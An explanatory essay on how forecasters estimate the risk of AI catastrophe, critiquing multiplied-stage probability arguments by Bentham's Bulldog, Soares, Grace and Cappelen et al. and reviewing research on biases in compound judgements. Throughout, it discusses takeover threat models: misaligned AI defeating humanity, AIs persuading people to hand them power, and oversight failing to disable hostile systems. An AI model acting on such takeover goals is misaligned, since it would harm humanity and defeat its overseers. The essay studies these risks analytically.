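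### The dispute over a 2.6% risk

Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares, the reviewer who gave Carlsmith's argument the highest overall probability. In a review of the book, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%. He listed five things that might prevent it and estimated the probability that each would do so if the earlier ones had failed.

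| What might prevent a catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it fails | Running product of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Researchers find better methods of alignment | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| An AI causes alarm and people shut it down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

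Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, since his probabilities were explicitly conditional. He also argued that his case differed from Silver's, because a candidate who passes three stages will very likely pass the rest, while better methods might still align an AI that ordinary training has failed to align.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that calling the probabilities "conditional" is not enough to avoid the fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog had defended his uncertainty about each stage by appealing to the outside view, which means estimating a probability from how similar cases turned out. Harms imagined someone using this approach to reason that humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century. Knowing nothing in particular about 2093, this person gives it a 99% chance of going well, and does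 the same for every other year. The probability of surviving all hundred years is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the risk of catastrophe is about 63%.

To get a risk of 2.6% from the same hundred stages, he would need to set each year's probability at about 99.97%. Intuition can't distinguish that from 99%. The example is a good reason not to estimate stages by intuition, but it doesn't show which of Bentham's Bulldog's five values is wrong, or whether it is too high or too low.

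Harms also has more specific objections, and these do change the number. One is that the list counts some of the same evidence twice. The better methods Bentham's Bulldog hopes for include training an AI in many environments and guiding its drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviour and discourages other behaviour. But ordinary training already includes such things, and anyone estimating that stage must assume that ordinary training has failed. Harms suggests merging the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success. That would leave the total unchanged, because 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09. The total rises only if a reader gives better methods less than a 70% chance of working once the repeated evidence is removed.

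Harms initially took "ordinary training" to mean only reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI's answers and developers train it to produce answers that would score well. A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* pointed out that the blogger had used the term loosely for current methods in general. Harms accepted that this might undercut much of his criticism of the stage. But the broader meaning makes the double counting worse, because it leaves fewer other methods that could work after ordinary training fails.

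Harms also objects that the shutdown stage contains five unstated conditions. An AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. At 80% each, these conditions give 33% instead of 60%. Harms is now multiplying stages himself, with middling values that he doesn't defend. His list is still useful because it shows how much the 60% estimate has to account for.

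Changing the original estimate one objection at a time gives the following totals. The 35% in the first row is an illustrative value.

| Change | New total |
|---|---|
| Better methods have a 35% chance instead of 70% | 5.6% |
| Better methods add nothing to ordinary training | 8.6% |
| Shutdown has a 33% chance instead of 60% | 4.4% |
| AI is certain to be able to defeat humanity | 3.2% |
| People misusing AI adds a separate risk of 8% | about 10% |

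The last row concerns Harms's complaint about missing routes. Bentham's Bulldog had already estimated the risk of catastrophes in which AI is not itself misaligned at about 8%, so including them changes the question more than it corrects him. Harms names other routes that fit the five stages poorly, such as one rogue system holding humanity hostage when most AIs are safe, or people gradually losing influence to AI without any attack. He gives no probabilities for these routes, which would have to add 2.6 percentage points to double the original estimate.

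If better methods have a 35% chance and shutdown a 33% chance, the total is about 9%. That would be a substantial correction, but still far from the near-certainty of the book's title. Even if the last three safeguards were sure to fail, the total could not exceed 27%, because Bentham's Bulldog thinks ordinary training has a 70% chance of being enough. The main disagreement is about that 70%. Harms thinks that existing AIs are not aligned and only look friendly because they are too weak to do much harm. Whether he is right depends on how training works, which the objection to multiplying probabilities does not address.

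The book's thesis is also conditional on somebody building superintelligence, so 2.6% is the wrong number to compare with it. Leaving out the chance that nobody builds it raises the estimate to 2.9%. Harms thinks a shutdown should also count as not building it, and leaving out the chance of a shutdown too gives 7.2% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8). He regards anyone who puts the risk below 5%, given that superintelligence exists, as overconfident or uninformed. Bentham's Bulldog's estimate is above that threshold only if a shutdown counts as not building superintelligence rather than as a safeguard, although his opinions are the same either way.

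### A forecast that events can partly check

Nobody can yet check an estimate of the probability of extinction, but some estimates made by multiplying many probabilities concern events that are already under way. One appears in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders entered in that year's Open Philanthropy contest. They multiplied ten probabilities, conditional on one another, and got a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less.

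| Factor | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour for human-level work | 16% |
| Companies build good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electric power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
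| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also applied their framework to the year 2100 and got 41%, which requires the ten factors to average more than 91%. They were evidently willing to give high probabilities when they thought there was enough time, so their low answer for 2043 isn't just due to timid guessing.

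A critic in the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* objected to the argument's structure. Suppose five independent quantities each follow a bell curve. Their sum has a 50% chance of being above average, but the chance that all five are above average is only 1 in 32, or about 3%. The critic argued that progress towards AGI is more like the sum, because very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive computers.

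Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had used conditional probabilities. These account for factors that influence each other, but not for factors that can make up for each other. In the example of the five quantities, learning that the first is above average leaves a 50% chance that the second is too, so the product of the conditional probabilities is still 3%. The critic then conceded that the paper allows for unusually efficient algorithms within the $25 factor. That answers part of the objection, but it also makes it harder to tell what the first two factors are for.

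Events since 2023 are most relevant to the estimate for chips. The research group Epoch AI found that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, a finding listed with 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* Three and a half years at that rate would multiply capacity by 64. This growth includes better chips as well as more of them, and nobody could sustain it until 2043. Even so, 46% now looks low.

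Faster coding could also bring forward both the algorithms for AGI and the savings in running costs, so those factors tend to rise together. Sanders doubted in 2023 that anyone had the algorithms, although he already found that GPT-4 made him a more productive programmer. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimate is that AI makes coding about twice as fast. His evidence ranges from a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times in a study by the evaluator METR to an average of 4 times in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff. METR thought its own result was biased downwards.

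Inventing AGI earlier would also leave it more time to learn. Sanders explained that if AGI already existed in 2023, slow learning would not be an obstacle by 2043, while an AGI invented in 2038 would have only about four years to learn nearly every human job. The 40% estimate for learning is therefore an average over many possible invention dates, and progress on algorithms should raise it.

Sanders's side has better support when it comes to physical work. He noted that self-driving cars were learning more slowly than teenagers despite huge investment, because companies can't simulate roads perfectly and have to gather experience on real ones. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but only after years of such driving. In a further reply under *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one of the two defended their doubts that productivity in building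 chip factories and power plants would suddenly explode. Faster coding is only weak evidence that it would.

The five derailment factors multiply to 38%, so the overall probability could not exceed 38% even if all the technical steps were certain. None of these dangers had stopped AI development by late 2026. If the risk is spread evenly over the twenty years, getting through the first sixth of that period raises the 38% to only about 44%.

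Suppose a reader leaves robots at 60%, uses that 44%, and raises algorithms to 85%, learning to 60%, running costs to 40%, and chips and power to 75%. The product is about 4%. These values are illustrative, and 4% is still low, but it is ten times the published estimate, and no single factor had to be multiplied by more than 2.5. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought even 3% was unlikely. Events have shown that the precision of their forecast was misleading, though they have not refuted the forecast itself.

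### Checking a product

A reader who meets a very small product can start by calculating how high the stage probabilities would have to be to give a different answer. The ten factors for AGI have a geometric mean of about 58%. A geometric mean of 79% would give a total of about 10%. If the forecaster cannot explain why 79% would be unreasonable, the evidence does not rule out 10%. The same calculation works on a high estimate of risk reached by multiplying the probabilities of the things survival requires, as with Doomimir's 24 problems.

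It also helps to merge some stages and estimate them again as one. Kaufman describes someone who puts the chance of a war at 50%, and the chances of war with Russia and war with China at 50% each. Unless the two wars could only happen together, the chance of a war must be higher than 50%, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. Bentham's Bulldog could directly estimate how likely AI is to end up aligned by any method, without first estimating how well ordinary training would do. An answer far from 91% would mean that splitting the question had affected his judgement.

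Before assigning a probability to a later stage, a forecaster should write down the most likely explanation of how the earlier stages succeeded, as the commenter did for cryonics. The forecaster should then take each stage in turn, suppose that it fails, and look for another way to reach the same outcome. The total must include the probability of any alternative found.

When stages resolve one at a time, the forecast can be checked more objectively. Passing a stage that had a 50% chance should double the overall probability, and passing one that had an 80% chance should multiply it by 1.25. If the forecaster's estimate rises by much more than that, and no outside news explains the jump, the earlier probabilities for the remaining stages were too low. Silver's estimates had failed this check by January 2016, before anyone had voted.

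## One path with many conditions, or many paths

Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog both treat catastrophe as the outcome that needs many things to happen. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares argued that this description fits survival instead. He was responding to people who couldn't see why he was so confident of catastrophe when it seemed to require such a specific series of events. He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI at more than 90% "in our lifetimes".

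### What survival would require

Soares sorts the requirements for survival into three groups.

1. The world has to be in a suitable state. There must be some way of using AGI that would prevent the world's destruction, and a leading organisation must know about it and accept it. That organisation needs time to build AGI and align it, so it must either be years ahead of its rivals or have very cautious ones. Governments must not get in the way.
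2. Researchers have to solve the technical problem. They must notice every lethal flaw early enough to fix it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
3. The organisation that builds AGI has to behave well. Its staff must care about alignment, tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, notice warning signs and avoid leaking the technology.

The groups contain about fifteen requirements in total, and Soares doesn't give a probability for any of them. He calls the list a toy model and admits that some items can substitute for others. For example, very good technical solutions might make up for a badly run organisation. Some items may also be easy to meet. One critic thought that if the other requirements hold, it is more than 95% likely that a workable way of using AGI exists. The same critic thought that AGI developers had already brought alignment researchers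 into their work.

A commenter on Soares's post, titotal, objected that Soares's model depends on an unstated premise that a rogue AI will win if humanity fails to meet the requirements. titotal thought this quite unlikely, and added that an AI could do things people don't want without driving them to extinction.

The missing premise could change the estimated risk a good deal. Suppose humanity has a 5% chance of meeting all the requirements. If a rogue AI always wins when they are not met, the risk of ruin is 95%. If it wins 60% of the time, the risk is 57%. The risk stays above 90% only if the AI wins more than about 95% of the time.

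Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied with reasons for the premise. He argued that human intelligence is easy to beat, since evolution hardly selected people for scientific ability and the average person can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head in under a second. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that needed about three days of practice against itself to surpass what people had learned about the board game Go in 2,500 years. Bensinger called this a strong hint, not a proof. His reply makes the premise explicit, but winning at Go is very different from defeating humanity, and he doesn't say how probable the premise is.

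### Requirements with a shared cause

Soares expects readers to accuse him of his own version of the multiple-stage fallacy, and he agrees that the requirements are correlated. A civilisation that can solve one of these problems is more likely to be able to solve the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate probabilities.

Suppose survival has six requirements, each with a 50% chance of being met. If they are independent, the chance of meeting them all is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. Now suppose they all depend on whether humanity is competent at handling AI, and that there is a 50% chance it is. A competent humanity has a 90% chance of meeting each requirement, and an incompetent one has a 10% chance.

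| | Competent humanity | Incompetent humanity | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets any one requirement | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Meets all six | 53% | 0.0001% | 27% |

Each requirement still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of survival is 17 times higher. Almost all of that chance comes from the competent case.

Soares concludes that listing more problems can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. This is true only if a competent humanity would be almost certain to solve every problem on the list. With the values in the table, extending the list from six requirements to fifteen lowers the chance of survival from 27% to 10%, even though the chance that humanity is competent is still 50%. If the fifteen requirements were independent, the chance of survival would be about 0.003%.

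The correlation makes the requirements' shared cause more important and their number less so. With the same 90% and 10% for six requirements, Soares's estimate of more than 90% ruin requires the chance of a competent humanity to be below about 19%. He thinks this chance is low, and his main evidence is the American government's response to COVID-19, which included banning private tests and confiscating protective equipment that states had bought. He also thinks most alignment researchers aren't trying to work on the problems he considers lethal. He says his argument would collapse if humanity quickly became much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. A critic who wants to change his mind should therefore argue about humanity's competence, since disputing one requirement at a time would achieve little.

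### Writing the same event both ways

If catastrophe requires all of several conditions, then humanity avoids it if any one of them fails. Logicians know this rule as one of De Morgan's laws:

not (A and B and C) = (not A) or (not B) or (not C)

The rule works in both directions, so people can describe any event as needing either all of one set of conditions or at least one of another set. A commenter on *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* called the choice a false dichotomy for this reason. Soares treats survival as conjunctive, meaning that several conditions must all hold, and Carlsmith treats ruin that way. In both arguments, the failure of any one condition is enough to produce the opposite outcome.

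An argument that ruin is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures would cause it, doesn't show that ruin is likely. Suppose that humanity must meet ten requirements to survive and that failing any one means ruin. If it has a 99% chance of meeting each requirement, given that it met the earlier ones, its chance of survival is about 90%. If the chance for each is 80%, its chance of survival is about 11%. The two arguments have the same form, so the difference comes entirely from the probabilities.

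Bensinger similarly argues in *the basic reasons i expect agi ruin* that AI could quickly overtake human scientists through any one of several advantages, such as speed or the ability to use more hardware, and would stay near human level for long only if none of them were enough. This is valid if each advantage is sufficient by itself. He needs evidence for that, and calling the argument disjunctive doesn't provide any.

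The choice of form matters when someone overlooks a possibility. Carlsmith may have missed routes to catastrophe, while Soares may have missed ways to survive, which would make Soares's estimate of the risk too high.

One reader of Soares's argument thought this made it impossible to justify confidence above 90%. He was sure that nobody would build a perpetual motion machine in the next century, because the laws of physics rule out even the designs he couldn't imagine. No such law rules out surviving AGI, so something Soares hadn't considered might save humanity. Another reader replied that he gave less than 5% to deep learning stalling for decades, less than 10% to regulation that would prevent ruin, and less than 10% to alignment turning out to be easy. These add up to less than 25%, so if nothing else could save humanity, the risk would be above 75%. The first reader then said he objected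 only to estimates above 90%, and agreed that an estimate above 50% didn't need a strong argument that ruin was disjunctive.

A long list of routes can inflate a probability, just as a long list of stages can shrink it. Suppose a forecaster won't give any route to catastrophe less than a 5% chance. Ten independent routes then give a total of 40%, and twenty give 64%, even if every route is impossible. Adding the chances, as if the routes excluded one another, would give 100% for the twenty. People rarely write out such a sum. They just say that the case for catastrophe is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes would be enough, so a reader can't check how much probability each route contributes.

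### One project and a series of projects

Another reply to Soares combines the two forms. Its author argues that several conditions must hold for any particular AGI project to cause catastrophe, but that humanity will probably build many AGIs and has to avoid catastrophe with every one. The estimates for the first project follow, each given that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Main estimate | Pessimistic estimate |
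|---|---|---|
| The AI pursues goals in a way that would give it a reason to take over if misaligned | 35% | 65% |
| Its developers fail to align it | 25% | 85% |
| It gets access to resources in the outside world | 75% | 85% |
| It is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe | 80% | 95% |
| All four | 5.25% | 45% |

Even with the pessimistic values, humanity is more likely than not to survive the first project. The author nevertheless put the total risk over all projects at about 25%, without showing how to derive that total from the risk for the first project.

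If every project had an independent 5.25% risk, the total risk would pass 25% at the sixth project and reach 66% after twenty. But the author expected the risk per project to fall as people gained practice and used aligned AIs for help. If each project were half as risky as the one before, the total would level off at about 10%. If each were only 20% less risky than the one before, it would level off at about 23%. The 25% estimate therefore depends heavily on how quickly people learn, which can't be worked out from the four conditions for the first project.

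The projects' outcomes are also correlated. If alignment is easy, most projects will go well, and surviving the first few would be evidence that the later ones are safer. This correlation lowers the total risk, for the same reason that a shared cause raised the chance of meeting all of Soares's requirements.

On this model, most of the risk comes after the first AGI. The author therefore recommended finding alignment methods that keep working as AI becomes more powerful, and limiting how many organisations can build it. The advice depends on gradual progress. If the first AGI became vastly more powerful than everything else within weeks, there might never be a second project, and most of the risk would lie in the first.

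### Grace's list of gaps

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, looks for missing steps in the argument for catastrophe itself. She reduces the argument to three claims: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and systems with such goals will very likely make the future bad. She lists fifteen gaps in these claims. She counts something as a gap if she doesn't know what should fill it, and she thinks some of the fifteen can probably be filled.

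After each gap, Grace describes what the world might look like if that gap matters. One gap concerns the word "goal-directed". A system that consistently does whatever best serves its goal has a reason to control anything that could affect the outcome. But a system can be useful without being so consistent. In the world she imagines, an AI working to make Walmart profitable makes plans and forecasts, but it doesn't invent technology to manipulate everyone's brain, because its designers didn't give it that kind of behaviour.

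The argument also leaves open how far an AI's values can differ from a person's before the result is a disaster. People's values differ from one another's too, and few people would call a future shaped by somebody else's values a catastrophe. Anyone making the argument therefore has to show that nobody can align AI closely enough to avoid disaster, not just that nobody can align it perfectly. If AI values were close enough, someone who knew only what an agent intended couldn't guess whether it was an AI or a human.

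These descriptions make the gaps easier to evaluate. The objection "You haven't shown that AI will have long-term goals" is hard to weigh by itself. But Grace describes a world full of clever AIs that care only about the near future, and readers can ask whether companies would really never want an AI to plan decades ahead. If that world seems implausible, the gap matters less.

Grace also compares learning values with learning faces. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving one component, such as boredom, out of human values could ruin the future. Grace replied that leaving the nose out of a face also ruins it, but that programs trained on many photographs almost never make that mistake. Soares objected that if you ask a program for the most face-like image possible, the result doesn't look human. Others pointed out that face generators produce typical faces and don't search for an extreme. The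 disagreement is about whether a powerful AI would act more like a face generator or a search for an extreme. An AI would also have to go from learning what people value to caring about it, and success with faces doesn't address that step.

Grace also tests the argument by replacing "AI systems" with "corporations" throughout. Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they can do things no individual can. The argument then seems to show that corporations will destroy humanity. A defender can answer that corporations consist of people, or that they aren't intelligent or coherent enough. But the defender then has to add those differences as premises to the argument about AI, where readers can examine them.

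Grace concluded that AI risk is a reasonable concern, but she couldn't see how anyone would come to think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. One reader suggested going through her hopeful worlds and listing the obstacles that remain in each. The reader, whose own estimate was 80%, thought the list might move someone towards thinking that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

Grace's descriptions partly support this reply. In one of her worlds, AIs have no property or votes but pose a constant risk of persuading people to hand them power. In another, they gain power slowly and might take over in the long run if nothing else changes. Catastrophe has not happened yet in either world. Her world of AIs that try to increase Amazon's market share within the law, and never find murder useful, looks more stable.

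The exercise shows that a critic can list many obstacles to survival, just as Grace can list many obstacles to catastrophe, but it doesn't fill any of her fifteen gaps. Those gaps overlap, so it would be a mistake to give each an independent 10% chance of preventing catastrophe and conclude that the chance of safety is 79%. Three of them concern whether an AI's values will be close enough to human ones, and a single discovery about training could settle all three. Soares's obstacles overlap too, so neither list's length is a good guide to the risk.

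### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) try to list the main ways humanity could survive and put probabilities on them. They start from an argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of the premises is false, and they describe two ways each could fail.

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
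- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it powerful enough.
- Alignment: powerful AI has goals that give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that does have such a reason.

They compare these four safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where a danger gets through only if the holes line up. The probability of destruction is the chance that all four fail, so each probability below is conditional on the failure of the safeguards above it. They also invented the five forecasters.

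| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Destruction** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks destruction is 6,561 times more likely than the strong optimist does. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply this ratio to survival. The optimist puts the chance of survival at 99.99% and the pessimist puts it at about 34%, a difference of a factor of about three.

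Cappelen and colleagues argue that the risk is at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance still has a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To get the risk down to 5%, that person must think alignment or oversight at least 75% likely to work, which they regard as quite a strong position. It is less strong than it sounds, because a 50% chance that alignment works and a 50% chance that oversight works if alignment fails combine to 75%. The 80% for the plateaus is harder to defend, because the estimate covers a few thousand years and a scientific obstacle or a ban would have to last that long.

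The long period also affects oversight. Even a 0.1% risk each year would give a 63% chance of catastrophe within a thousand years if the risk never fell and the years were independent. Cappelen and colleagues expect researchers to respond to safe systems by building more powerful ones, so that periods of danger keep returning. They also note that if alignment fails because AIs are in conflict with people, those AIs will be harder to oversee. Someone estimating the chance that oversight works should therefore assume the AIs are already hostile, which probably makes that chance lower than it would be without the assumption.

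Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, disputes Cappelen and colleagues' case against alignment, arguing that they fail to show that powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity. Countries, for example, often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept the general point, but answer that countries deter each other because their power is comparable, and that people might not be able to deter a vastly more powerful AI.

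The philosopher Leonard Dung found a survival story missing from the list, in which there are many superhuman AIs and the aligned ones keep the misaligned ones in check. He concluded that the method gives an upper bound on the risk, since there could be other omitted ways to survive. Adding a fifth safeguard with a 20% chance of working if the other four fail would lower the moderate optimist's total from 6.25% to 5%. Cappelen and colleagues agreed in principle but doubted that they had overestimated the risk by much. They compared their approach to predicting whether a friend will miss a party, where a list of the obvious reasons usually covers what happens.

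Kate Vredenburgh found an omission with the opposite effect. Some risks build up gradually, as the risk of a financial crisis does when banks become more dependent on one another and keep less cash. AI could weaken many connected institutions in the same way without any single system being especially powerful, so reaching a technical plateau might not make humanity safe. Cappelen and colleagues replied that if weak AIs caused extinction over hundreds of years, that would not count as a technical plateau under their definition. The model therefore covers such cases, but its first probability becomes harder to estimate because a forecaster has to judge whether AI will stay too weak to destroy humanity even slowly and indirectly.

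### Five kinds of extinction

Cappelen and colleagues deliberately leave out how AI would destroy humanity. Critch and Tsimerman concentrate on that question but don't assign probabilities. They sort scenarios into five categories by who, if anyone, intended to kill. Each scenario goes into the first category that fits, so none is counted twice. A forecaster who gave each category a probability could therefore add the five numbers to get the total risk of AI killing nearly everyone. The total would not cover extinction through falling birth rates, which Critch and Tsimerman exclude, or a permanent loss of control that left people alive.

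Each category comes with a scenario. In the scenario about states, governments program drone fleets to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses certain lines, and each retaliation triggers another until nearly everyone is dead. In the scenario about institutions, a robotics company at war with governments releases a deadly pathogen and hopes to use its private vaccine as a bargaining chip.

Each story requires several conditions to hold, so it is less likely than the category it illustrates. A flaw in the vaccine plot would not rule out extinction caused by a company. The stories also vary in how well they answer "But how?". In the scenario about individuals, terrorists rehearse an attack in a simulated world until they have removed every flaw from the plan, then carry it out and kill most or all of humanity. The rehearsals explain why the attack might go smoothly, but Critch and Tsimerman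 don't describe the attack itself, so the step from a small group's plan to billions of deaths is unspecified.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set a stricter standard for such stories. An initial failure has to spread, people have to fail to stop it, and the survivors have to be unable to recover. Each step needs its own argument. Evidence that AI could cause a terrible disaster doesn't show that nobody would survive, because people live in many places and can adapt. Blocking one essential step makes that route safer, but other routes may remain, and several may depend on the same weakness. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate the probability of extinction.

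Other writers count the routes differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes earlier classifications with two, three or four kinds of risk. One has misuse by bad actors, systemic risks and rogue AI, while another has malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. The extra category in the second doesn't by itself mean the total risk is higher, because dividing one route in two increases the number of routes but should leave the total risk the same.

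In Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak describes four ways AI could turn out badly: misuse, loss of control, concentration of power and a geopolitical shift towards authoritarian countries. He then adds a catch-all category for whatever this list might miss, a "hot mess" in which many factors combine and no single cause is to blame. He guesses that if AI turns out badly, it will be in this last way. Many of his bad outcomes fall short of extinction, so the guess doesn't apply directly to p(doom). But if more than half of the risk were in the catch-all category, a forecaster who added up only the other four would get less than half of the true total.

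## How well people judge long chains and incomplete lists

To assess Soares's requirements for survival, Grace's gaps or Barak's catch-all category, a reader has to estimate how likely it is that many conditions all hold, or how much a list leaves out. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how well people make such estimates. The classic experiments used marbles, cars and invented people rather than AI, but the errors people made in them predictably affect how people judge arguments with gaps.

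### Chains and alternatives

In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between gambles, some on a single event and others on a series of events. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes three of these bets, in which people drew marbles and put each one back before drawing again.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
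| Draw one red marble from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one red in seven tries, choosing the worse bet both times. Tversky and Kahneman think people start from the number in front of them, 90% or 10%, and don't move far enough away from it. They found the same habit when they gave school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median guess was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 but only 512 for the same numbers in ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320.

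People therefore tend to overrate plans that need many steps to succeed, and to underrate the chance that a complicated system will fail because one of its parts does.

Overestimating the chance that every condition holds makes AI seem too dangerous when an argument lists conditions for catastrophe, as Carlsmith's does, and too safe when it lists conditions for survival, as Soares's does. Suppose catastrophe requires seven conditions, each with a 90% chance given the earlier ones. The risk is 48%, but a reader who stays too close to 90% might guess 75%. If survival requires seven such conditions instead, the same guess of 75% for survival implies a risk of 25%, when the true risk is 52%.

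This is compatible with Yudkowsky's view that listing many stages makes an event look too improbable, because the errors are different. Bar-Hillel's subjects knew the probability for each draw but combined them incorrectly, while Yudkowsky's forecasters combine their probabilities correctly but choose the wrong ones. A reader who hears a long argument and forms an overall impression risks combining the probabilities incorrectly. Multiplying on paper prevents that error, but a reader who fills in a table like Carlsmith's may still choose the wrong probabilities.

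### Detailed stories

Adding a detail to a story can't make the story more probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people easily forget this. They described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and worried about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second answer, even though it can't be the more likely one.

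Some students might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". In a new group, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Training helped, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the mistake when they rated both statements.

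Two of their other experiments are closer to AI forecasting. In one, from April 1982, a group of students estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. Another group estimated the chance that a California earthquake would cause such a flood that year. The average estimates were 2.2% for any such flood and 3.1% for one caused by a California earthquake.

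That July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union a probability of 0.14% on average. The other group gave a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a break 0.47%, more than three times as much. Nobody contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version, but the analysts' experience with scenarios evidently didn't prevent the error in the group averages.

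Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people finding it natural to ask how likely an effect is if its cause has occurred. A break in relations would be quite likely after an invasion, and that high conditional probability raises people's estimate that both will happen. An added detail has the most influence when it is plausible and people wouldn't have thought of it themselves. Adding a sharp rise in oil prices to a 30% fall in American oil consumption raised the estimate only from 0.22% to 0.36%, probably because people who imagine the fall think of the price rise anyway.

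People will therefore probably find an AI risk argument more convincing when it includes a mechanism, even when the added detail makes it less probable. Critch and Tsimerman's story of a robotics company that releases a pathogen is likely to persuade some people who would dismiss the bare statement that a company might use AI to kill everyone. Those people may be underrating the bare statement or overrating the story.

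Comparing two estimates can help show whether a story revealed an overlooked route to disaster or only made one plot seem too likely. Suppose someone gives AI a 1% chance of killing everyone, then reads a story about how it could happen and gives that particular plot a 3% chance. The estimates can't both be right, because the total includes the plot. If the story revealed a route they had overlooked, they should raise their total to at least 3%. If they still think 1% is right for all routes combined, they should lower their estimate for the plot, probably by a lot. Tversky and Kahneman agree that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using a scenario as the main way of estimating a probability.

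### Missing branches and divided categories

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978), used one for a car that won't start, with seven main branches that included the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". They asked a group of experienced mechanics how many of 100 imagined cases of a car not starting belonged to each branch. Another group did the same using a tree with three branches removed.

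All the cases from the missing branches should have moved into "all other problems". Among the mechanics, that category grew by only about half as much as it should have, because they gave the rest of the missing cases to the branches they could see. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same effect, people who knew more about the subject were less biased, but they didn't fully correct for the missing branches either.

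The mechanics had to account for exactly 100 cases, but a person estimating the total risk from AI has no fixed total, so their estimate may leave out the probability of any route they forget. A catch-all category like Barak's is a sensible precaution, but the mechanics had one too and still put too few cases in it.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people thought a branch was more important when the diagram split it in two. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) gives a general account of this kind of effect, in which people judge the probability of a description of an event rather than of the event itself, and usually give a more detailed description a higher probability. For example, people think a death is more likely to be from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than from "natural causes", although the two phrases cover the same deaths.

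People might take the longer list as a hint that the researcher thinks natural causes are common. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked each person to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Nobody could read a hint into that digit, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

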